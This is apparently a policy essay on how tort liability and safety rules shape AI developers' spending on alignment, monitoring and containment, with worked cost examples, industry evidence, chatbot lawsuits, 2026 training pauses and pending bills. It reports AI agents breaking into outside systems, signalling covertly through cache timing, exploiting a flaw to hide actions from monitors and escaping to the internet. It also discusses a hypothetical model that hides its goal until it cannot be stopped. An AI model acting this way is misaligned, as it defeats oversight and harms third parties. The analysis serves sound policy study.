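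In the running example, a developer with $1 trillion has a model with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $4 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the model also causes an average of $4 billion of ordinary harm, such as fraud and break-ins. The developer is strictly liable and can pay for all of the ordinary harm. All the figures are invented.

| What the developer buys | Cost | Saving in expected damages | Harm prevented |
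| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment work that halves both risks | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Monitoring that stops three quarters of the ordinary harm | $1 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Legal protection that defeats half of the ordinary claims | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | None |

Net of cost, monitoring is worth $2 billion to the developer, legal protection $1.9 billion and alignment work $0.5 billion. Once the developer has the monitoring, alignment work would save it only another $1.5 billion, so the developer does not pay for any, even though the work would still prevent $4.5 billion of harm.

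The developer's limited assets cause this result. If the developer could pay for the whole catastrophe, alignment work would save it $4.5 billion even with the monitoring in place, and it would buy both alignment work and monitoring. It would also buy the legal protection, which is cheap enough to be worthwhile whether or not the developer could pay in full.

Developers describe monitoring, alignment and security as complements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. Monitoring can also give alignment researchers examples to study. But monitoring is much easier to budget for than alignment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running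 the monitored models, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Nobody can yet give a similar cost estimate for making a model less deceptive.

### A model that behaves well until nobody can stop it

Liability makes alignment work a developer's best investment only if the developer knows which work lowers the risk, the failure first shows up in small harms, and courts reject cheaper responses. The hardest case is a model that has a hidden goal and behaves well as long as people can still shut it down.

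Anthropic could tell that its training on ethical reasoning had worked because the model misbehaved much less in tests. A model that hides its goal while waiting for a better opportunity might show no misbehaviour in tests before or after the training. Suppose one project costs $50 million and trains the model to pass behavioural tests, while another costs $2.5 billion and removes the hidden goal. If both models pass the same tests, even a developer that fully expects to pay for a catastrophe cannot tell which project lowered its expected liability, and it will be tempted to choose the cheaper one. Researchers are trying to detect hidden goals in a model's internal computations, which could eventually allow developers to distinguish the two models.

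Such a model would also cause no smaller harms before the catastrophe, so victims would have nothing to sue over, juries would have no near misses to punish, and insurers would have no claims to learn from. The developer would still face liability for the catastrophe, but in the example that makes the alignment work worth only $1 billion to it, and nothing if no court would survive.

The early failures that Weil expects from less patient systems would be a useful warning if developers looked for the underlying cause. But a developer could instead train away each failure as it appeared, and end up with a model that fails only in ways the developer's tests do not reveal.

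A court applying negligence would probably accept the cheaper responses if they were customary. Custom would not excuse the developer under strict liability, but the case would reach court only after the catastrophe.

Containment is more useful here than legal protection, because it can work even if nobody knows the model's goal. A model that cannot reach the internet has fewer chances to get out of control. But the barriers have to improve as the model becomes more capable. During a pause in training in September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through the timing of a processor's cache, without a network connection or shared files.

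OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is somewhat reassuring about present models. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026 that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

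### Test results as evidence in court

A developer has to look for hidden flaws before it can fix them. But negligence depends partly on what the developer knew or should have known, so a developer may be better off not looking.

Suppose a new test for deception costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The flaw would cost $500 million to fix, or lead to $2 billion of harm if the developer left it alone. A developer that found the flaw would fix it, because it would probably lose in court if it ignored a known danger. Its expected costs are:

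| Rule | Without the test | With the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, if no court would say it should have run the test | $0 | $60 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $60 million |

Under negligence, the developer saves $60 million by staying ignorant of the flaw. Under strict liability, it owes the damages whether or not it knew, so testing for the flaw saves it $140 million.

Strict liability weakens the incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it. Victims still have to prove that the model caused their losses, and the developer's own test results may be their best evidence. If victims could win only a quarter of their cases without those results, a developer that did not test would expect to pay $50 million, less than the cost of testing and repairs. Test results could also support punitive damages for recklessness, or alarm customers and regulators.

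Trout and colleagues report that companies already hide the findings of investigations into cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other companies do not learn from the attacks. Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI will be different.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that litigation has the opposite effect, because plaintiffs can demand a developer's design records, which gives the developer a financial reason to build systems whose safety it can document. Each effect seems plausible for a different kind of work. A developer will want records of the precautions a court is likely to ask about, but it has less reason to look for dangers that no court has heard of, and research into hidden goals is mostly a search for such dangers.

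Published safety rules can become evidence too. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that the GPT-4o model drew up a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers argue in the complaint that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". These allegations are unproven, but the lawyers would have had less evidence to cite against a developer that had published no rules.

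OpenAI may have treated copyright differently because of liability. Copyright owners have well-established claims and can afford to bring them, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors suggests. OpenAI could also have had other reasons, such as copying being easier to define than bad medical advice.

The law can protect some safety information without protecting the developer from liability. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) notes that American medical device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. A statute generally keeps these reports out of civil trials, so that companies have less reason to hide problems. Trout and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting to a government database of AI incidents. Neither measure would make a developer run a test it would rather avoid, but the developer would have less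 to fear from reporting the result.

### Evidence from medicine and manufacturing

Studies of other industries show how liability has affected the choice of precautions and research. American courts judge doctors mainly by what other doctors do. Between 1977 and 2005, about 16 states switched from comparing doctors with others in the same area to comparing them with doctors nationally. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) used hospital records to compare changes in these states with changes elsewhere.

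Where care had been worse than the national norm, the new rule demanded better care from doctors, and the results improved:

| Measure | Estimated change |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −7.3 percent |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −45.6 percent |
| Injuries to mothers during childbirth | −30.2 percent |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −41.9 percent |

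The new rule in effect allowed doctors to do worse where care had been better than the norm, but quality there did not clearly fall. Laws that capped damages for pain and suffering had no clear effect either. Doctors seem to have responded more to what the law required of them than to the size of the awards.

These figures come from a draft, and at least one depends on how the data are weighted. When Frakes and Jena used different weights, avoidable admissions fell by 26 to 35 percent. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) conclude only that treatment may improve when the law sets a higher standard. Insurers also pay most awards against doctors, and usually do not base a doctor's premium on past claims. The finding about caps is therefore weak evidence about a developer that pays its own damages.

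Other researchers disagree about the effect of limiting damages. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (abstract reproduced by Public Citizen), found that preventable hospital injuries became more common after five states capped damages between 2003 and 2005. Rubin and Shepherd, however, link American reforms passed between 1981 and 2000, most of which made suing harder or less rewarding, to about 24,000 fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. Given these mixed results, larger damages may not always produce more care.

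The malpractice study gives the most encouraging evidence for a law that sets a demanding standard of care. But doctors in the states with worse care could copy methods that others already used, whereas no AI developer has a proven method of removing hidden goals.

Liability can also affect how much companies spend on research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimated that liability costs at their average level raised research intensity (roughly, research spending relative to sales) by 15 percent, but that very high costs reduced it. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims about defective designs.

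This is a correlation across companies at one point in time, so companies with risky products might have done more research anyway. The research measured also includes work that had nothing to do with safety. In AI, a 15 percent increase in research spending could easily go to making models more capable.

Galasso and Luo looked more directly at safety, following 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large set of lawsuits over one type of device, it became about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Other companies selling the same type of device also applied less often, with a drop about half as large. Applications recovered after the litigation ended, which took about seven years on average.

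The devices that defendants introduced during and after litigation appeared safer, because injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them. Galasso and Luo did not know how many devices were in use, so they could not calculate the risk to each patient. The share of patents that concerned safety also rose during the lawsuits, then returned to its earlier level. This is fairly good evidence that lawsuits redirect research towards safety, but the companies made this change after they had learned from patients' injuries what to fix.

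The delay may occur partly because a new design can suggest the old one was defective. State rules on using a redesign as evidence vary, and Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. A developer being sued over one version of a model might hesitate to retrain it for the same reason.

Companies can also respond to liability by leaving a market. After the jaw implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. DuPont and other large suppliers then became reluctant to sell to any implant maker. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) estimates that patenting of implants fell 36 percent relative to other medical devices, even excluding the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers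 did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business. Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

Patents measure invention, not safety, and some of the missing implants might have hurt people. The paper estimates the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries avoided. The paper suggests the same could happen in AI. The developer of a general-purpose model might refuse to supply hospitals, where mistakes lead to expensive claims, but keep selling the unchanged model to everyone else.

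### What chatbot makers changed after lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products several times after families sued over deaths:

- In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. The same day, the company announced a clearer reminder that its characters are not real people, a notice after an hour of use, and changes to its models for minors.
- In December 2024, days after two families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.
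- In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, and in October it said it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, with advice from clinicians, to respond better to users in distress.
- Also in October 2025, Character.AI announced that minors would lose access to open-ended conversations by late November.
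- In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. Critics had complained that the model was too agreeable.

Retraining a model to respond better to a suicidal teenager is alignment work. Parental controls and a ban on minors restrict who uses the model and how, while a reminder that characters are not real warns users and could also help the developer in court. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI defended itself in the Raine case by blaming the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use". OpenAI was seeking legal protection while also improving the model.

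The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, especially when a company announced changes on the day it was sued. But they also brought bad publicity and political attention. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies about how their chatbots affect children, and Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its ban. OpenAI had also withdrawn an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued.

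GPT-4o's removal shows how misleading the timing can be. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February, the day after Bowen Wan reportedly died, but her death cannot have been the reason because nobody found her until 14 February. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since responded to her parents' lawsuit by saying that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations.

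It is also unclear how well the changes worked. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT had his age and that nobody received a warning when he asked it about ending his life 23 days before his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want OpenAI to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety. If the allegations are true, the safeguards introduced after Adam Raine's death failed in a very similar case.

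Eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed further complaints in about a week that October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI therefore has a growing financial reason to prevent harms of this type. But relatives can discover these harms by reading a chat log, and training a chatbot to handle them better gives little evidence about whether an agent has a hidden goal.

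### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, although no court had ordered them to.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said its largest planned run would wait until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security. On 31 August, Anthropic announced changes after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Anthropic had halted external cyber tests and stopped its riskiest training environments for several weeks.

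In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed on 1 October without internet access. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

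Liability explains these decisions rather poorly. Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI, and the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses would have weakened its claim. OpenAI said it had contained the September incident, in which case hardly anyone would have had a claim for damages. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that cared mainly about avoiding lawsuits would have told as few potential plaintiffs as possible, although the law may have required some of these notices.

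Still, lawyers would have had a reason to recommend a pause. After July, OpenAI could no longer plausibly call such an attack unforeseeable. A second victim would have found it easier to prove negligence and might have sought punitive damages for recklessness.

Reputation probably mattered more, since businesses have to trust an agent before they let it into their systems. But reputation explains the August pauses better than the November one. Anthropic announced the November delay after it had sold its shares to the public, so the announcement did not help it sell them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged "costly delays". He may still have hoped to reassure customers and investors in the longer run.

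Companies sometimes restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding stricter laws. Anthropic had already promised the White House that it would police itself, but Amodei then asked for more regulation. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require independent safety audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. Someone seriously worried about the risk would ask for this, but it would also suit a company that had accepted a delay and wanted its rivals to accept one too.

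Both companies said they acted out of concern for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's August measures: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. Amodei described the November delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk. A company would probably say such things whatever its motives, but genuine concern combined with fear for its reputation fits the events better than liability does. Concern alone had not been enough to prompt such measures earlier in the year. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

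Much of the companies' work during the pauses was containment and monitoring. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, and Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person. OpenAI said it chose to train without internet access partly because of "the current state of alignment research", meaning it did not trust alignment to be enough. Anthropic later moved more than 100 specialists to safety work, which included both alignment and security, but the published accounts do not give the number assigned to each.

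Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in published safety reports on its models, but it paused the risky tests only in response to break-ins at other organisations.

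Fewer break-ins after these pauses could mean that the models are better aligned or only that the companies are better at containing them. Except for Anthropic's delay in November, each pause followed visible misbehavior by a model. A model that was waiting to misbehave until nobody could stop it would have stayed in its sandbox, and its training would have continued on schedule.

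## How proposed laws combine liability with safety rules

Instead of waiting for an accident and a lawsuit, a government can tell developers in advance what to do, for example by requiring a test or forbidding a release. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four questions for choosing between the two methods:

1. Does the company or the regulator know more about the risk and how to reduce it?
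2. Could the company pay for all the harm it might do?
3. How likely is the company to escape a lawsuit?
4. Which method costs less to administer?

Liability works well for companies that understand their own risks, can pay for the harm they cause and expect victims to sue. It is also usually cheaper than safety rules, because courts deal only with companies that have caused harm, while inspectors have to check every company. Rules set in advance work better when a company could not pay or would probably never face a claim.

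### The four questions applied to AI

Developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to prefer liability to safety rules, though a weaker one than in most industries. A developer knows how it trained its model and how the model behaved in tests, and an agency cannot require the $2.5 billion safety measure if it has never heard of it. But developers do not fully understand their models, and governments may know more than they do about who is trying to build biological weapons. An agency that received incident reports from every developer might also notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

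A developer's limited ability to pay is a reason to add safety rules to liability. The developer with $1 trillion refused the measure because it cost $2.5 billion and saved only $1 billion in expected damages. If a rule required the measure and the regulator always caught offenders, a fine of a little over $1.5 billion would persuade the developer to adopt it. If the regulator caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion, which a leading developer could still pay. The developer would owe the fine whether or not the catastrophe happened, so its limited assets would matter much less. Liability still helps, because without it the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion even if the regulator caught every offender.

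Companies tend to escape lawsuits when the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Many harms from agents and altered open-weight models are like this, although OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach within days. Safety rules that required developers to keep records of what their agents did and to report serious incidents would make lawsuits easier, because victims would have a better chance of finding out whom to sue.

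Liability normally costs less to administer than safety rules, but so few companies train the most capable models that inspecting them all would be fairly cheap. If an agency spent $100 million a year on inspections, that would be one-fortieth of the $4 billion in expected harm that the one safety measure prevents.

By these tests, liability can deal with most fraud, break-ins and bad medical advice, but catastrophes also require rules. Shavell concluded that governments should often use both. In another 1984 article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he showed that a regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need with rules alone. Liability gives companies with unusually high risks a reason to do more than the minimum, if they can pay damages.

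### Tort law at the centre or in the gaps

According to Weil's summary, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. They worry that tort law develops too slowly, cannot deal adequately with very large harms, and may not stop a developer that misjudges the risk. Weil instead wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, with other measures used where it falls short.

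He argues against relying on rules. Requiring precautions that everyone agrees are worthwhile adds little, in his view, because a developer that expects to pay for its harms would probably take them anyway. For less certain precautions, a regulator has to compare costs and benefits that it understands less well than the developer does, so it will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Rules are also a poor way to make companies look for new safety methods, because a regulator can only require methods that exist.

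Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, as a model for AI. He argues that a cap might be acceptable for nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe. He thinks no rules could make AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability.

Liability would lead developers to take worthwhile precautions without safety rules only if they expected to pay for nearly all the harm they cause. Because developers' assets are too limited to cover all the harm they could cause, Weil proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. If legislatures do not adopt these measures, the argument for ordinary safety rules becomes much stronger.

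The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Weil wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages before any case arises, rather than leave the matter to judges. His insurance requirement would also work much like a licence, and he calls it "a bit of a hybrid". He accepts that some problems may need direct rules, including election interference and open-weight releases that speed up rivals, because courts cannot easily award damages for them. Security may also need direct rules, since a developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers without help from its own government, however much it would owe after a theft.

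Which institution will learn enough in time remains in dispute. The proposal by Van der Merwe and colleagues depends on an agency that can write useful rules while the science is immature. Weil's depends on legislatures adopting a form of punitive damages that has no precedent, and on juries being able to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Neither seems safe to count on, which is a good reason to use both rules and liability. A rule can bind a developer that is overconfident or could not pay for the harm it caused, and liability gives a solvent developer a reason to take precautions that the regulator has missed.

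### The main proposals

Most of the liability proposals in Congress have not come close to passing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, later introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill about hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

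Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) covers the Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn.

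Two state bills take opposite approaches. New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers strictly liable (National Law Review, *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*). Illinois's SB 3444 would create a liability shield, protecting developers from damages if they meet the conditions stated in the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

The strictest proposal is a model bill for legislators to adopt, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published by the institute, summarises the bill. It applies only to general-purpose models that could cause a catastrophe and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

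| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Standard | Cap, insurance or defence | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability | No defence that the model acted on its own | Model text, published July 2026 |
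| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially alter or intentionally misuse a system | Harm to businesses and consumers | Product liability | Contracts cannot unreasonably limit liability | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Failure to use reasonable safeguards (developers), recklessness (operators) | Reasonable safeguards protect a developer | Senate bill, announced around 1 October 2026 |
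| CLAIM Act | Developers and operators of agents | Harm done by agents, including hacking | New right to sue | – | House draft, October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and some deployers | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, psychological anguish | Negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty | Contracts cannot unreasonably limit liability | Senate draft, March 2026 |
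| New Jersey A5607 | Anyone who makes a chatbot available | Injury to a user | Strict liability | Reasonable care is no defence | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, but only for intentional or reckless harm if they meet the conditions | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Shield | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Back in the Senate's Assignments committee since May 2026 |

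Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Senate Judiciary Committee, in its summary of the AI LEAD Act, lists compulsory insurance or punitive damages for near misses among the bills' provisions. The two bills would therefore do little about harms a developer cannot pay for.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would let a victim sue the deployer in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach. A hospital that used an agent from a nearly bankrupt start-up would then take on the start-up's liability, so it would have reason to choose a supplier with more money. If the developer was solvent and in court, the judge would dismiss the claims against a deployer that had done nothing wrong.

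The bill would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers before offering an AI system there. The attorney general could seek a court order against developers that did not. Naming an agent makes a company easier to sue, but it does not make the company's assets easier to seize.

### Strict liability or recklessness

The Future of Life Institute supports strict liability mainly on the grounds that developing these models remains highly risky even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. Its bill would declare such development ultra-hazardous, which would settle by statute whether it counts as an abnormally dangerous activity.

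The bill would do so only when the harm is catastrophic, so near misses would remain under existing law. This threshold is odd because developers are least able to pay for catastrophes. The developer with $1 trillion would still refuse the $2.5 billion measure. The bill would matter more for a disaster costing, say, $50 billion, which several developers could pay for. The bill also lets victims add up the harm over 12 months, so a model that did $500,000 of property damage to each of 2,000 businesses in a year would reach the $1 billion threshold.

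New Jersey's bill has no such threshold. A provider would owe damages for any injury to a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. But the bill defines a provider so broadly that it could include a shop with a customer-service chatbot, and the shop could do little to make the model safer. The bill also would not entitle a stranger to damages if an AI agent broke into their computer, because the stranger is not a user.

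Hawley has tended to speak of recklessness. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says that people who make a product "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room. He predicts that developers would train their models more carefully if they expected to be liable, which is the third premise.

A recklessness standard would give developers even more reason than negligence does to avoid testing, because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. The AI Agent Accountability Act seems stricter than Hawley's speeches suggested. As MeriTalk describes it, a developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place when it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agent could hack. Under this standard, which is close to negligence, a developer that ignored obvious signs would be liable, but one that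 skipped an unusual test probably would not.

Operators would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage. If the bill uses those words, a court would have to decide whether "recklessly" refers to the operator's state of mind or the agent's. Only the operator's seems workable, because an agent has no state of mind in law.

The AI LEAD Act would offer several grounds for a claim, which suit different failures. To prove a defective design, a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Showing this is manageable if the developer left out a standard filter, but it could be impossible if the model has a hidden goal. Blackburn's draft would drop the requirement when a design is "manifestly unreasonable". The AI LEAD Act would instead let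 plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to argue that harm of this type ordinarily comes from a defect, which resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for plain malfunctions.

### Harm during a developer's own tests

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in OpenAI's own tests, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered most of them. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own use, which should cover internal testing. But among private parties, only individuals and groups of individuals could sue, and in federal statutes an "individual" is normally a human being. As a company, Hugging Face would probably have to persuade the US attorney general or a state attorney general to sue, even though the bill mentions harm to businesses.

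Hugging Face would do better under the AI Agent Accountability Act. OpenAI built and ran the agents, and it knew they could hack because it was measuring their hacking ability. The bill would not require proof that OpenAI's staff intended the attack. The case would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the alarms of May and June would be strong evidence that they were not. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which counts the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion as a loss. If the same definition applied, Hugging Face could recover those costs, which ordinary tort law might not allow.

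The bill would also let the attorney general and state attorneys general ask a court to stop an agent's developer or operator. This could prevent a second intrusion while victims of the first were still waiting for damages. Murphy says executives would face prison.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by its model, so it does not seem to require a sale either. The Hugging Face breach was far too small to count as catastrophic.

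The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. Mondaq notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. If developers expect future laws to apply retroactively, they have a reason to be careful before any law passes, although a new law cannot change decisions they have already made.

### Misuse by others and open weights

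The proposals differ most in how they treat harm a developer's model causes when someone else uses it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a company that published a model's weights would, for five years, be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. If several developers of frontier models contributed to the harm, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost in proportion to their contributions.

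The five-year limit probably weakens deterrence only slightly. Copies of the weights will still exist in the sixth year, but by then people will usually be able to do the same damage with other models, so the original release will add less to the danger. A limit also gives the developer a date after which it can stop reserving money for claims. However, five years of strict liability might stop some companies from publishing weights at all.

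Deployers, universities and users would owe nothing under the institute's bill, and a contract requiring them to reimburse the developer for damages would be void. This puts the cost on the company that can retrain the model. It also means the bill gives deployers no incentive to limit an agent's access to dangerous equipment, although they could still be liable for negligence under existing law. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft instead treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses a system.

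The Hawley–Murphy bill could come close to banning the release of open-weight models that are good at hacking, even though it does not mention open weights. A court might decide that a safeguard is not reasonable if someone who downloads the model can remove it in an afternoon.

### Whether obeying a safety rule is a defence

A law that combines safety rules with liability must specify whether a developer that follows the rules can still be sued. Suppose the law requires a $100 million test. A developer that can pay for all the harm it causes could also take a further safety measure, which costs $2.5 billion and would reduce its expected damages by $4 billion. If passing the test is a complete defence, the developer has no reason to take the further measure, but it still has one if passing is only evidence of care.

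Shavell argued in 1984 that following a regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability, because a regulator sets one standard for many companies and some of them are more dangerous than average. Making compliance a defence does give developers more legal certainty and make them more willing to keep honest records. It also does little harm if the required precautions are already the right ones, but that is unlikely for AI.

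Illinois's SB 3444 would have given AI developers a generous defence against liability for "critical harms". According to the Illinois General Assembly, the bill covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing to train. Critical harms include mass deaths from weapons made with a model's help, and from acts that a model carried out without human intervention and that would be crimes if a person did them (BillTrack50, 2026). A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for these harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could also have qualified for this defence by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making an agreement with a federal agency.

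The Illinois bill's liability shield would begin at about 100 victims or $1 billion of damage, where the Future of Life Institute's strict liability also begins. A careless developer would owe $900 million if its agent did $900 million of damage, but might owe nothing if the agent did $1.1 billion. The shield would do little to weaken deterrence of a $4 trillion catastrophe, since no developer could pay for one anyway. It would weaken deterrence most for disasters costing between $1 billion and a few hundred billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay for and the threat of damages would otherwise deter.

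OpenAI supported an Illinois bill on AI liability in catastrophes as a step towards consistent safety rules across the states, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement to Fortune (2026). Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents to the state's attorney general.

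SB 3444 had a 15 May deadline for a vote in the full Senate. On 22 May, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, which decides which bills go forward. Illinois adopted a different law that summer, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Daily Herald reports that the act requires annual third-party audits, the first such requirement in the country, and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

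California also considered what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September 2026 without the shield. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an approved audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a jury may consider the audit and still find the developer liable.

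The audits under SB 813 are also voluntary. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until 2028 to write the requirements for auditors. Developers may pay the auditors, but the payment can't depend on the result. An audit could help a developer prove reasonable care in a negligence case, so the law gives careful developers some reason to get one. If developers that expect to do badly decline, the audits will reveal least about the riskiest companies.

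Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper (2025). Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, and the victim still has to prove the same things as before.

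### The Trump administration and the companies

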